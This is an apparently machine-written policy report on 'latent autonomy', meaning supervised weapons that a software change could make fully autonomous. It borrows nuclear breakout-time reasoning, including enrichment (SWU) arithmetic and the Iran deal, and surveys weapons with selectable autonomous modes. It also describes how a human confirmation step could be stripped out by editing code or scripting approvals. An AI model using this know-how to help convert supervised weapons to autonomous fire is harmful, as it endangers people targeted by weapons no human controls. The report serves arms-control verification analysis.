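# Latent autonomy and breakout time: verifying limits on weapons that software could make autonomous

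## What is latent autonomy, and why is it a problem for arms control?

Latent autonomy is the unused ability of a supervised weapon, or a force of such weapons, to become fully autonomous through a change of software, settings or orders. A supervised weapon is one whose attacks a human must order, or can watch and stop. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human ordering or supervising the attack. Governments have discussed restrictions on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and some researchers propose a ban that would leave remotely controlled weapons legal. Such a ban has to distinguish remotely controlled weapons from fully autonomous ones, even though the same machine may be able to operate as either.

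An armed drone's onboard computer might find a vehicle through the camera, compare it with a library of permitted targets, mark it on an operator's screen and wait for the order to launch a missile. With a different program, or one changed setting, the same drone could launch the missile after the comparison without waiting for an order. An inspector who walked around the drone on the ground would see the same airframe, lens and antenna either way. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that real autonomous weapons may look exactly like remotely operated ones, and that autonomy may be "just a setting".

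### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, as Kallenborn defines it, a person selects the target and orders the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon picks its own targets and nobody watches or can override it. The first two kinds of weapon both count as supervised, but one with a human on the loop is closer to full autonomy. Its operator only has to stop watching, whereas a weapon that needs an order for every shot has to be changed before it can fire without one.

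The phrase "select and engage" comes from US policy. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person. A "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which makes it roughly equivalent to a weapon with a human in the loop. The directive's autonomous category is wider than fully autonomous weapons as defined above, because it includes weapons with a human on the loop. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

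Engaging a target means attacking it. Selecting one is harder to define. The Pentagon defines it as the determination that a given target or group is to be engaged. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether this requires the operator to move a cursor over the target's image, and whether saying "Go" is enough if only one group of targets is in play. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon has not made clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one at a time under the original order.

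Writers draw the line between "automatic" and "autonomous" weapons in different places. Gubrud and Altmann take "autonomous" to imply more complex information processing and a more complex link between that information and what the weapon does. They suggest that a treaty could set a threshold using some measure of complexity, or simply list the devices it treats as automatic, such as proximity fuses, mines and heat-seeking missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) focuses on how the software is made. The older Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Developers train machine-learning systems instead of writing their rules, and cannot reliably predict how those systems will behave in conditions unlike the training data.

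The difference between if-then rules and trained classifiers matters more for how far anyone should trust a weapon than for whether its autonomy is latent. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the core problem is that the environment triggers the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know the specific target, time or place of the attack. Both a gun that runs on if-then rules and a drone with a trained image classifier can fit that description. Either can have latent autonomy if it currently attacks only on a human order or under human supervision.

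### What verification is for

Parties to an arms control agreement give up weapons on the understanding that the others will too. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) explains that without checks, a party that secretly kept its weapons could fatally attack an honest one, and fear of this gives even honest parties a motive to hide some of their own. Verification is meant to remove that motive, but it does not have to catch every violation. Under the classic standard, set by former US deputy secretary of defense Paul Nitze, if the other side goes beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect it early enough to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt 2021).

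So Nitze's test is partly about time. Even if monitors spot a conversion the moment it begins, the other parties have only as long to respond as the conversion takes. That could be a year in which to protest, impose sanctions or rearm, or it could be ten minutes. The safety of a ban therefore depends heavily on how long conversion takes, though this is an inference from Nitze's test, not something Nitze wrote about autonomous weapons. One converted drone is unlikely to be militarily significant, so the time that matters is how long it takes to convert a useful part of a force.

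Software shortens that time and also undermines inspection. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update its weapons after the inspectors leave. An update is far quicker than building another missile or a uranium enrichment plant. Altmann adds that armed forces would probably refuse to let foreigners read their control software. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing, technicians could soon afterwards upload a version that lets the weapon attack by itself. He concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack autonomously.

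Much of this difficulty comes from the scope of the proposed treaty. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and mounting points under the wings are visible from outside. Altmann would prefer such a ban on security grounds too, but he counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones and does not expect them to give the drones up.

### The software switch

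Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton, and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund, described the problem in a May 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour limits on military robots. They noted that American policy already allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track, identify, group and rank targets without help, and to control the attack once an operator gave a "go" signal. Only that signal still had to come from a person. They wrote that converting such a weapon to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared to be under human control. Gubrud (2015) later wrote more bluntly that, except for target selection, the Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon have every technical capability of a fully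 autonomous one.

Being able to switch a weapon to autonomous mode is of little use if that mode fails in combat. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann also wrote that fully autonomous weapons with real military power would probably need extensive development and testing in autonomous operation, and that a state would find it hard to hide a programme of that size.

How reassuring this is depends on the treaty. Gubrud and Altmann allowed that the testing might take place under human supervision. If a treaty permitted weapons with a human on the loop, those tests would be legal, which suggests that other parties could not treat them as evidence of an intention to cheat. Kallenborn thinks that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. His claim is compatible with Gubrud and Altmann's,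 because autonomy that a commander would rely on against a capable enemy is probably harder to build than crude autonomy. States may also have done much of the difficult work already while building supervised weapons. Just Security's article describes weapons that can now operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

### Four routes to full autonomy

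Gubrud and Altmann had two kinds of change in mind, a switch and an installation. Cases in later work suggest a finer division into four.

The fastest way to make a weapon autonomous is to turn on a dormant mode, an autonomous firing mode that the weapon already has but its users keep switched off. Nobody has to write or install anything. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, described a defensive version to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. When too many missiles are heading for a ship, he said, an operator can "basically flip on the algorithm" of its rapid-fire gun. Conversion takes about as long as the order takes to arrive, though the weapon is fully autonomous only if nobody keeps supervising it.

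Other weapons have no separate autonomous mode, but their software performs every step of an attack except one, where it stops for a human to confirm. Just Security's article gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example. The drone can reportedly carry out the entire mission cycle by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on whether to attack. A programmer could remove this step by editing the weapon's software, or could leave the weapon unchanged and have another computer send the confirmation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the decision to strike is moving out of the drone and into the command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If so, a drone could receive exactly the message that a human used to send, and an inspector could examine all the code on board without finding a change, though this is again an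 inference.

Gubrud and Altmann considered the case in which a state installs new software on remotely controlled vehicles that already carry sophisticated sensors and general-purpose computers. The installation may be quick, but someone must first write, train and test the software. A state can do that work in a laboratory years ahead and keep the software off its weapons until it wants to use it. In the meantime, the weapons would pass even a complete inspection because they would contain nothing forbidden.

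The slowest route is to add hardware, because someone has to buy the parts and technicians have to open every weapon. A cheap drone that sends video to a pilot but has no onboard computer able to recognise a target would need at least a processor, and perhaps better sensors, to become autonomous. Kallenborn would treat the absence of a specialised AI chip in a captured drone as strong evidence that it lacked autonomous capabilities. Under this report's definition, a force that needs new hardware has no latent autonomy, only the ability to build different weapons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting supervised weapons in a similar position by fixing their permitted functions in hardware that an update cannot alter, so that changing them would require new hardware.

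### Approval in name only

Even if nobody changes the software, operators might approve every target the computer proposes within a second or two. One cause could be automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, in a discussion of leaders under stress, describes this as trusting a machine's information and analysis over one's own judgment. Another cause could be habit. Schneider told Horowitz about an AI coding assistant that kept asking for permission. After pressing the key for "yes" many times, he looked up how to stop the requests and found a setting that did it.

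Whether a force that drifts into this habit has become fully autonomous depends on the definition. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) defines fully autonomous weapons by the lack of "meaningful human control", and a person who approves everything unread arguably has none. Gubrud and Altmann would also reject the practice, because they require a commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and otherwise to hold fire. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon remains semi-autonomous because the operator has selected the target. The Pentagon does require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but an operator can still approve targets without exercising that judgment.

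Nominal approval falls outside the definition of full autonomy given at the start, because a human still orders each attack, however carelessly. Excluding it also makes military sense, because it delivers only part of the advantage that other parties to a ban would fear. Altmann thinks the strongest motive for autonomous attack is faster reaction, since a force no longer has to wait for radio links and human thought. Nominal approval removes the wait for human thought, but it keeps the communication delay, fails when the enemy jams the link, and still needs a person to answer for every attack.

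Leaving out unread approvals has drawbacks, though. The legal and moral objections to letting machines choose whom to kill apply almost as strongly to an unread approval as to no approval, yet a record of button presses would show a human approving every shot. Removing the confirmation also takes only a small change, such as letting one keypress approve all future targets or having a short script press the key. If nobody is watching either, the weapon is then fully autonomous.

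### The missing estimate

Nuclear policy has long had terms for this kind of unused ability. Nuclear latency is how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could build one, and breakout time is how long it would take to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. By extension, the breakout time of a supervised force is how long it would take to become fully autonomous.

No published work appears to make that extension explicitly. Writers on autonomous weapons mostly use the nuclear case as a contrast. Kallenborn contrasts code, which is invisible, with the centrifuge cascades that reveal an enrichment programme, and Lamberth and Scharre contrast a software update with the building of an enrichment plant. The nearest theory is in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which classifies technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the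 technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses are harder to tell apart, states need more monitoring to detect a violation. The theory concerns the line between civilian and military use, so applying it to latent autonomy, which blurs the line between permitted and forbidden military uses, is an inference.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of a breakout time for autonomy, either for any country's force or for a hypothetical one. Altmann writes that a state could upload an autonomous version "quickly", and Lamberth and Scharre write that an update is "far quicker and easier" than building a missile, but neither source gives a time in hours or weeks.

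## How do nuclear scholars define latency and calculate breakout time?

The political scientist Scott Sagan defines nuclear latency by how quickly a state could build a nuclear weapon. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), he argued that most political scientists who claimed to measure latency were measuring industrial development instead.

### From car factories to enrichment plants

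In 1984, Stephen Meyer drew up a pioneering checklist of indicators of latent capability, including steel, electricity, nitric acid and engineers. He could not count bomb designers directly, so he used stand-ins. If a country had run a research reactor for three years, he assumed it had nuclear engineers. If it manufactured cars, or assembled cars and made radios or televisions, he assumed it had specialists in electronics and explosives. He counted 34 countries with a latent capability in 1982. Richard Stoll's updated count for 1992 was 48, based on the assumption that any country could buy uranium on the world market.

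Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke cut the list to seven indicators in 2007. On their scoring for 2001, Trinidad and Tobago ranked above North Korea. Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and no reactor experience, but it met the other five criteria. North Korea failed three because it had too little nitric acid and too few chemical engineers and explosives specialists. But North Korea had already separated plutonium from reactor fuel, and it tested a bomb five years later. South Africa ranked below Egypt, which had two research reactors, even though South Africa had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kg of highly enriched uranium after dismantling them.

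Sagan argued that these checklists measured self-sufficiency, meaning whether a country could eventually build a bomb with no outside help. No country has ever done so, since even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on foreign scientists, and the Soviet Union also used spies. How quickly a country can build a bomb depends mostly on its access to fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. To make its own, a country needs either an enrichment plant or both a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

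Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, based their Nuclear Latency dataset on enrichment and reprocessing plants, which answers Sagan's main complaint. They found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and only 10 of them went on to acquire arsenals. They also found preliminary evidence that latency deters attack. But knowing that a country has a plant is not enough to determine how quickly it could build a bomb.

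Engineers have tried to estimate directly the time needed to build nuclear weapons. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated one year for nine countries that already had access to fissile material, including Japan and West Germany. The team estimated four years for fifteen countries that had a reactor but no other source of fissile material, and at least six years for all other countries. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided a first uranium weapons programme into 196 tasks and calculated that a crash effort would need just under five years to produce six weapons.

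Sagan objected that both teams relied on American experience. A government in a hurry might skip much of the testing that American designers require, while a badly run programme might take far longer than an American one. The time needed also depends on what the government wants to build. Outside observers often say Japan could have a nuclear weapon in six months to a year. An internal Japanese study reportedly estimated three to five years, because it assumed a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. Sagan concluded that any general measure of latency is likely to be "a chimera".

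A later thesis, *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, uses simulation to address part of this. The user maps the possible routes to a deliverable weapon and estimates how long each activity takes, and the program calculates an expected time and a spread around it. For South Korea, adding a commercial enrichment plant or either of two kinds of reprocessing shortened the expected time. The method still assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon.

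Not everyone uses "latency" in Sagan's sense. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve it for capabilities that a country accumulates without any plan for a weapon, and put such a country more than two years from a bomb. A country that deliberately builds up the option is "hedging", and one that could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to is a "threshold" state. Their scheme combines time with intent. Sagan's definition leaves intent out, which makes it the better model for latent autonomy, since a weapon's software would take just as long to change whether or not its designers had meant to leave the option open. (The application to autonomy is an inference; neither work discusses it.)

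### Separative work and the 2015 Iran deal

Breakout time is only the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, so analysts can calculate it. Its best-known use was in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States. The Obama administration wanted limits that would keep Iran at least a year away from producing that much material.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas and splits it into one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Operators link centrifuges so that the richer stream passes through more of them until it reaches the uranium-235 content they want, which is below 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The depleted uranium left over is called tails.

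Separative work is the standard measure of how much effort this sorting takes. Engineers count it in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. The formula therefore adds the purity of what comes out and subtracts the purity of what goes in. Separative work is a convenient measure because a centrifuge of a given type does roughly the same amount each year, whatever level it is enriching to.

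The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as the benchmark for one bomb. At 90% enrichment, that means 27.8 kg of uranium. Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the tails contain 0.3%. Because no uranium disappears, the plant needs about 6,062 kg of feed and leaves 6,035 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed:

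27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400 SWU

An operator with plenty of uranium can reduce the separative work needed by extracting less U-235 from each kilogram. With tails at 0.4%, enrichment takes about 4,700 SWU and 8,000 kg of feed. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, which he wrote shortly before the deal.

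The deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, for ten years. Heinonen estimated that each centrifuge could produce 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Together they could produce about 3,800 to 5,060 SWU a year, so 5,000 SWU would take 12 to 16 months.

Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. This contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough to yield roughly a quarter of the material for a bomb. Enriching it from the natural level had already taken around 900 SWU, by the same formula. If Iran used this stock first, about 4,100 SWU of work would remain, which would take 10 to 13 months. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives the IR-1's average output before 2016 as about 0.8 SWU a year. At that rate, the remaining work would take almost exactly the 12 months that the administration announced.

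A larger stock makes much more difference. Early in 2015 Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1s and close to eight tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5%. Heinonen calculated that Iran would need six to seven months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but only three months if it started from the stock.

The level of enrichment matters even more than the quantity. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. Natural uranium has 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. At 20%, only 28 of those 993 remain, so the centrifuges have done almost all the removal needed to reach 90%. The shares of work below come from the formula, with tails at 0.3% throughout.

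| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 atoms for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work to reach 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 184 | 64% |
| 20% | 28 | 90% |
| 60% | 5 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% |

The formula for breakout time is exact, but analysts have to estimate its inputs. For a deal that left Iran with 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, Heinonen estimated a breakout time of seven to eight months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated a year for 6,000 centrifuges and the same stock of uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), analysts differ over how efficient the centrifuges are, how many would break, how fast Iran could rearrange them or install more, and how much material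 it would waste.

How a deal achieves a one-year breakout time also matters. Early in 2015 an article from the American think tank FPRI criticised limits that Iran could quickly undo. A cap on low-enriched uranium works only if Iran keeps shipping out or converting what it produces, so Iran could blame a technical fault, let the stock grow and shorten its breakout time before anyone was sure of a violation. Iran had also proposed to reduce its output by spinning its centrifuges more slowly. Other critics, cited by FPRI, replied that this would leave Iran "a flip of the switch away" from a dash for the bomb. That proposal is the closest nuclear parallel to a supervised weapon with a dormant autonomous mode, because Iran would have kept its full capability and could have restored it by changing a setting. The final deal instead capped the number of installed centrifuges.

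### Detection has to be faster than conversion

The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", which its 2001 safeguards glossary, quoted by FPRI, defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Secondary sources sometimes misstate these figures. The Arms Control Association's 2020 paper gives 4 kg for plutonium, while Levite and Dalton give the correct 8 kg. Many writers also shorten the uranium figure to 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, although the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in it.

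Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides. It estimates one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

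According to the glossary passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, these estimates assume that a country already has every necessary facility, has tested its processes, perhaps on dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Detection time, the longest a violation could run before monitors recognise it, should "correspond approximately" to conversion time. The agency may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

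The IAEA turns this principle into timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors need to check. The goal is to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials inside it, and one year for low-enriched uranium. But a country that diverted metal could finish in 10 days, well within the one-month goal.

Even a detection time that matched conversion time exactly would be too long for Nitze's test, because other states would learn of the violation just as it succeeded. Heinonen therefore treats the breakout time that a deal needs as the sum of two periods, detection time and what he calls action time, the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. In the terms used here:

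breakout time ≥ detection time + response time

He thought that if Iran broke the rules openly, the IAEA would notice within two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are swabs that pick up traces of enriched uranium. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and questions would take at least another month. He estimated that this would leave other governments three or four months to respond, which he called "an extremely short time".

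The same inequality should hold for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, although no source applies it to them. A great advantage of the nuclear version is that physics sets a minimum breakout time. With a known uranium stock and a known number of centrifuges, no leader can order the enrichment to finish sooner.

### Objections to breakout time

At the end of the breakout period, a country's enriched uranium is still in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The country still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the explosives around it and fit the result to a missile or other delivery system. Estimates of how much time this adds vary widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence judged in 2015 that Iran would need a year for these steps but could work on them while it enriched, so the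 total was also about a year. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.

Some analysts still use breakout time because fissile material is easier to monitor than the rest of a weapons programme. Lincy and Milhollin point out that work on the other components can take place on a laboratory scale and is hard to detect. Levite and Dalton warn that a measure based on material can be very misleading, but they accept that fissile material is the bottleneck outsiders can most easily observe and quantify. It is also the only part of a weapons programme that any international body has a mandate to monitor. Breakout time may therefore be a poor forecast of when a country will have a weapon but still a reasonable estimate of how long others can expect to see what is happening.

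Measuring the time to just one bomb is harder to defend. Without a test, nobody could be sure that the design worked, but testing its only bomb would leave Iran with none. FPRI called the usual figure "nominal" breakout time and contrasted it with "effective" breakout time, the time to make enough material for a usable weapon. It thought that even three bombs' worth might not be enough, because a first test could fail. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, which supports the deal that FPRI attacked, agrees that Iran would be very unlikely to break out for one weapon, and adds that waiting for several would give other states more time to detect and stop it.

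How much longer it takes to make material for five weapons than for one depends on the starting stock. Lincy and Milhollin use five warheads as the goal. They estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more powerful model, would need at least four months to make enough material for one weapon from natural uranium, and a year and eight months for five. In May 2025, Iran had a large stock of uranium already enriched to 60%. Enriching enough of it for one weapon would have taken only 96 separative work units (SWU), and Iran's plants could do about 130 SWU a day. Making enough for five weapons would have taken less than a week longer than making enough for one.

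Hidden sites are a more serious problem because the standard calculation leaves them out. The 12-month figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors monitored, but US intelligence thought it was more likely to use secret ones. Using secret plants would be a form of sneak-out, which means reaching a forbidden capability through hidden preparation instead of an open dash. Heinonen described two ways Iran might do this. It might build an entire secret supply chain, from uranium mine to enrichment plant, or it might take low-enriched uranium from a declared plant and finish enriching it at a small secret one.

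States have hidden nuclear programmes before. Heinonen lists the Soviet centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years, and surprises in Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea. South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before the IAEA saw the programme. Lincy and Milhollin say that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and rushed to build a bomb, probably because it would risk detection and an attack on those sites. Better centrifuges also make enrichment easier to hide. The 3,000 IR-2m machines in their example would fit into about 32,000 square feet, twice the area of a professional ice rink.

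The deal's defenders replied that its negotiators had not relied on breakout time alone. The agreement also gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites promptly, and American and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout at declared or secret facilities. Limits on declared material also slow a sneak-out, provided that the country has declared all its material. The secret plant in Lincy and Milhollin's example would need months if it started from natural uranium, but days or weeks if Iran could smuggle in uranium already enriched to 20% or 60%.

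A short breakout time does not show that a country wants a bomb. Iran began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, after the United States withdrew. The Arms Control Association reported that by June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to between three and six. Yet Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance, and the State Department judged that it was not working on a weapon. The association worried that people would treat breakout as a deadline for military action. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, when the estimated breakout time was under a week, although the United States had publicly assessed that year that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon".

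The case for limiting capability anyway is that intentions can change much faster than centrifuge halls can. In a 2004 speech that Sagan quotes, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, made this point about countries with the know-how to build a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, a former Obama official, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response", according to the April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service paper. A State Department official told the service that the figure also helped in "selling it politically".

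FPRI doubted that the extra time would achieve much. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants, and that a government that had already begun a dash for a bomb was unlikely to negotiate. Iran might also be more reluctant to start if it expected an immediate attack. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, disagreed, arguing that a short breakout time would leave military intervention as the only possible response. Calculations of separative work can't settle this dispute because it is about how governments behave in a crisis.

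### Iran in late 2026

In May 2025, the month before the strikes on Iran, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, estimated Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants and would have detected a move to weapons-grade uranium. After the strikes, Iran had far less capacity to enrich uranium, but it was also much harder for outsiders to check what it was doing.

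US intelligence agencies have estimated how long Iran would need to build a finished weapon, which is longer than breakout time. According to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, their estimate was three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and about nine months to a year afterward. It had not changed two months into the second US-Israeli campaign, which began in February 2026 and mostly hit conventional military targets. In August, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The New York Times that Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less".

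In August, the Arms Control Association estimated that producing the material alone would take Iran a matter of weeks if it regained access to its stockpile and about 100 advanced centrifuges, as reported in Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Lincy and Milhollin assume that the IR-6, one of Iran's most powerful models, does 6.6 SWU a year. At that rate, 100 machines would do the necessary 96 SWU in about 53 days, which supports the estimate. Before the strikes, Iran had more than 1,700 IR-6s in its two main plants.

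Both conditions are uncertain. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, but inspectors have been unable to verify the stock since June 2025. American and Iranian officials said during 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. In October the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear how the strikes had affected Iran's ability to produce nuclear weapons and how long Iran would now need to turn material into a weapon.

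Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, a day before the bombing began and inspectors were due to visit. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it also did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Three days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war ended permanently. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, there was no verified evidence that Iran had used the inspectors' absence to move closer to a bomb, but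 the IAEA could not establish whether the uranium was still where it had last been or whether anyone had enriched it further.

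## Which weapons can already change from supervised to autonomous fire?

Just as an estimate of nuclear breakout time starts with a count of centrifuges, an estimate for autonomous weapons would start with a count of supervised weapons that could fire without a human order. Nobody appears to have published such a count, but there is public evidence about several kinds of weapon. Air-defence systems with automatic modes are the best documented. The evidence on attack drones is newer and weaker, although drones matter more to a ban because armies use them in huge numbers and often against people.

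### Guns and missiles with a selectable mode

Under set conditions, the American systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* says that Israel's Iron Dome also has a completely autonomous defensive mode. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a human-supervised autonomous mode.

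Such a mode is a dormant mode while the crew keeps it off. When the crew selects it, the computer that was already tracking incoming missiles also begins to fire at them. Neither source gives a time for the change. Michael Horowitz's remark that a ship's operator can "flip on the algorithm" suggests that the change takes seconds, but he was speaking informally and gave no figure. Preparation may take longer, since someone first has to set the conditions under which the weapon may fire.

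After a weapon switches to autonomous fire, a person normally keeps watching and can still stop an attack, but may have very little time to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this kind of oversight fails in realistic combat conditions. It wants US law to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with an exemption for time-critical defensive systems.

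Other states have little reason to fear a fast switch on a Phalanx, which mostly protects the ship that carries it, but a sentry gun can shoot people. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDaam Systems, can carry a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher and can detect a person in total darkness. The specification in Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety", so the maker openly offers both modes. The specification leaves out what the safety is, who can release it and how long that takes. The safety could be a mechanical lock on the gun or a password on the operator's console. An inspector would trust the lock much more, because whoever maintains the console could remove the password.

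Some offensive weapons also have selectable modes. The Harop, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target, can operate fully autonomously or with a human in the loop, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*. In autonomous mode it homes in on radio emissions, such as those from an air-defence radar, so it does not need software to recognise vehicles or people in images.

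### Drones that finish an attack alone

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Ukraine has around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can cut.

The last few hundred metres before the target are the hardest to fly by hand, because the enemy may jam the video and the target may move fast across the screen. Engineers have therefore automated the steering over that stretch, which they call terminal guidance. On current Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera on the drone, the operator locks the target and the onboard computer flies the rest of the way. This description comes from *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set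 of tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

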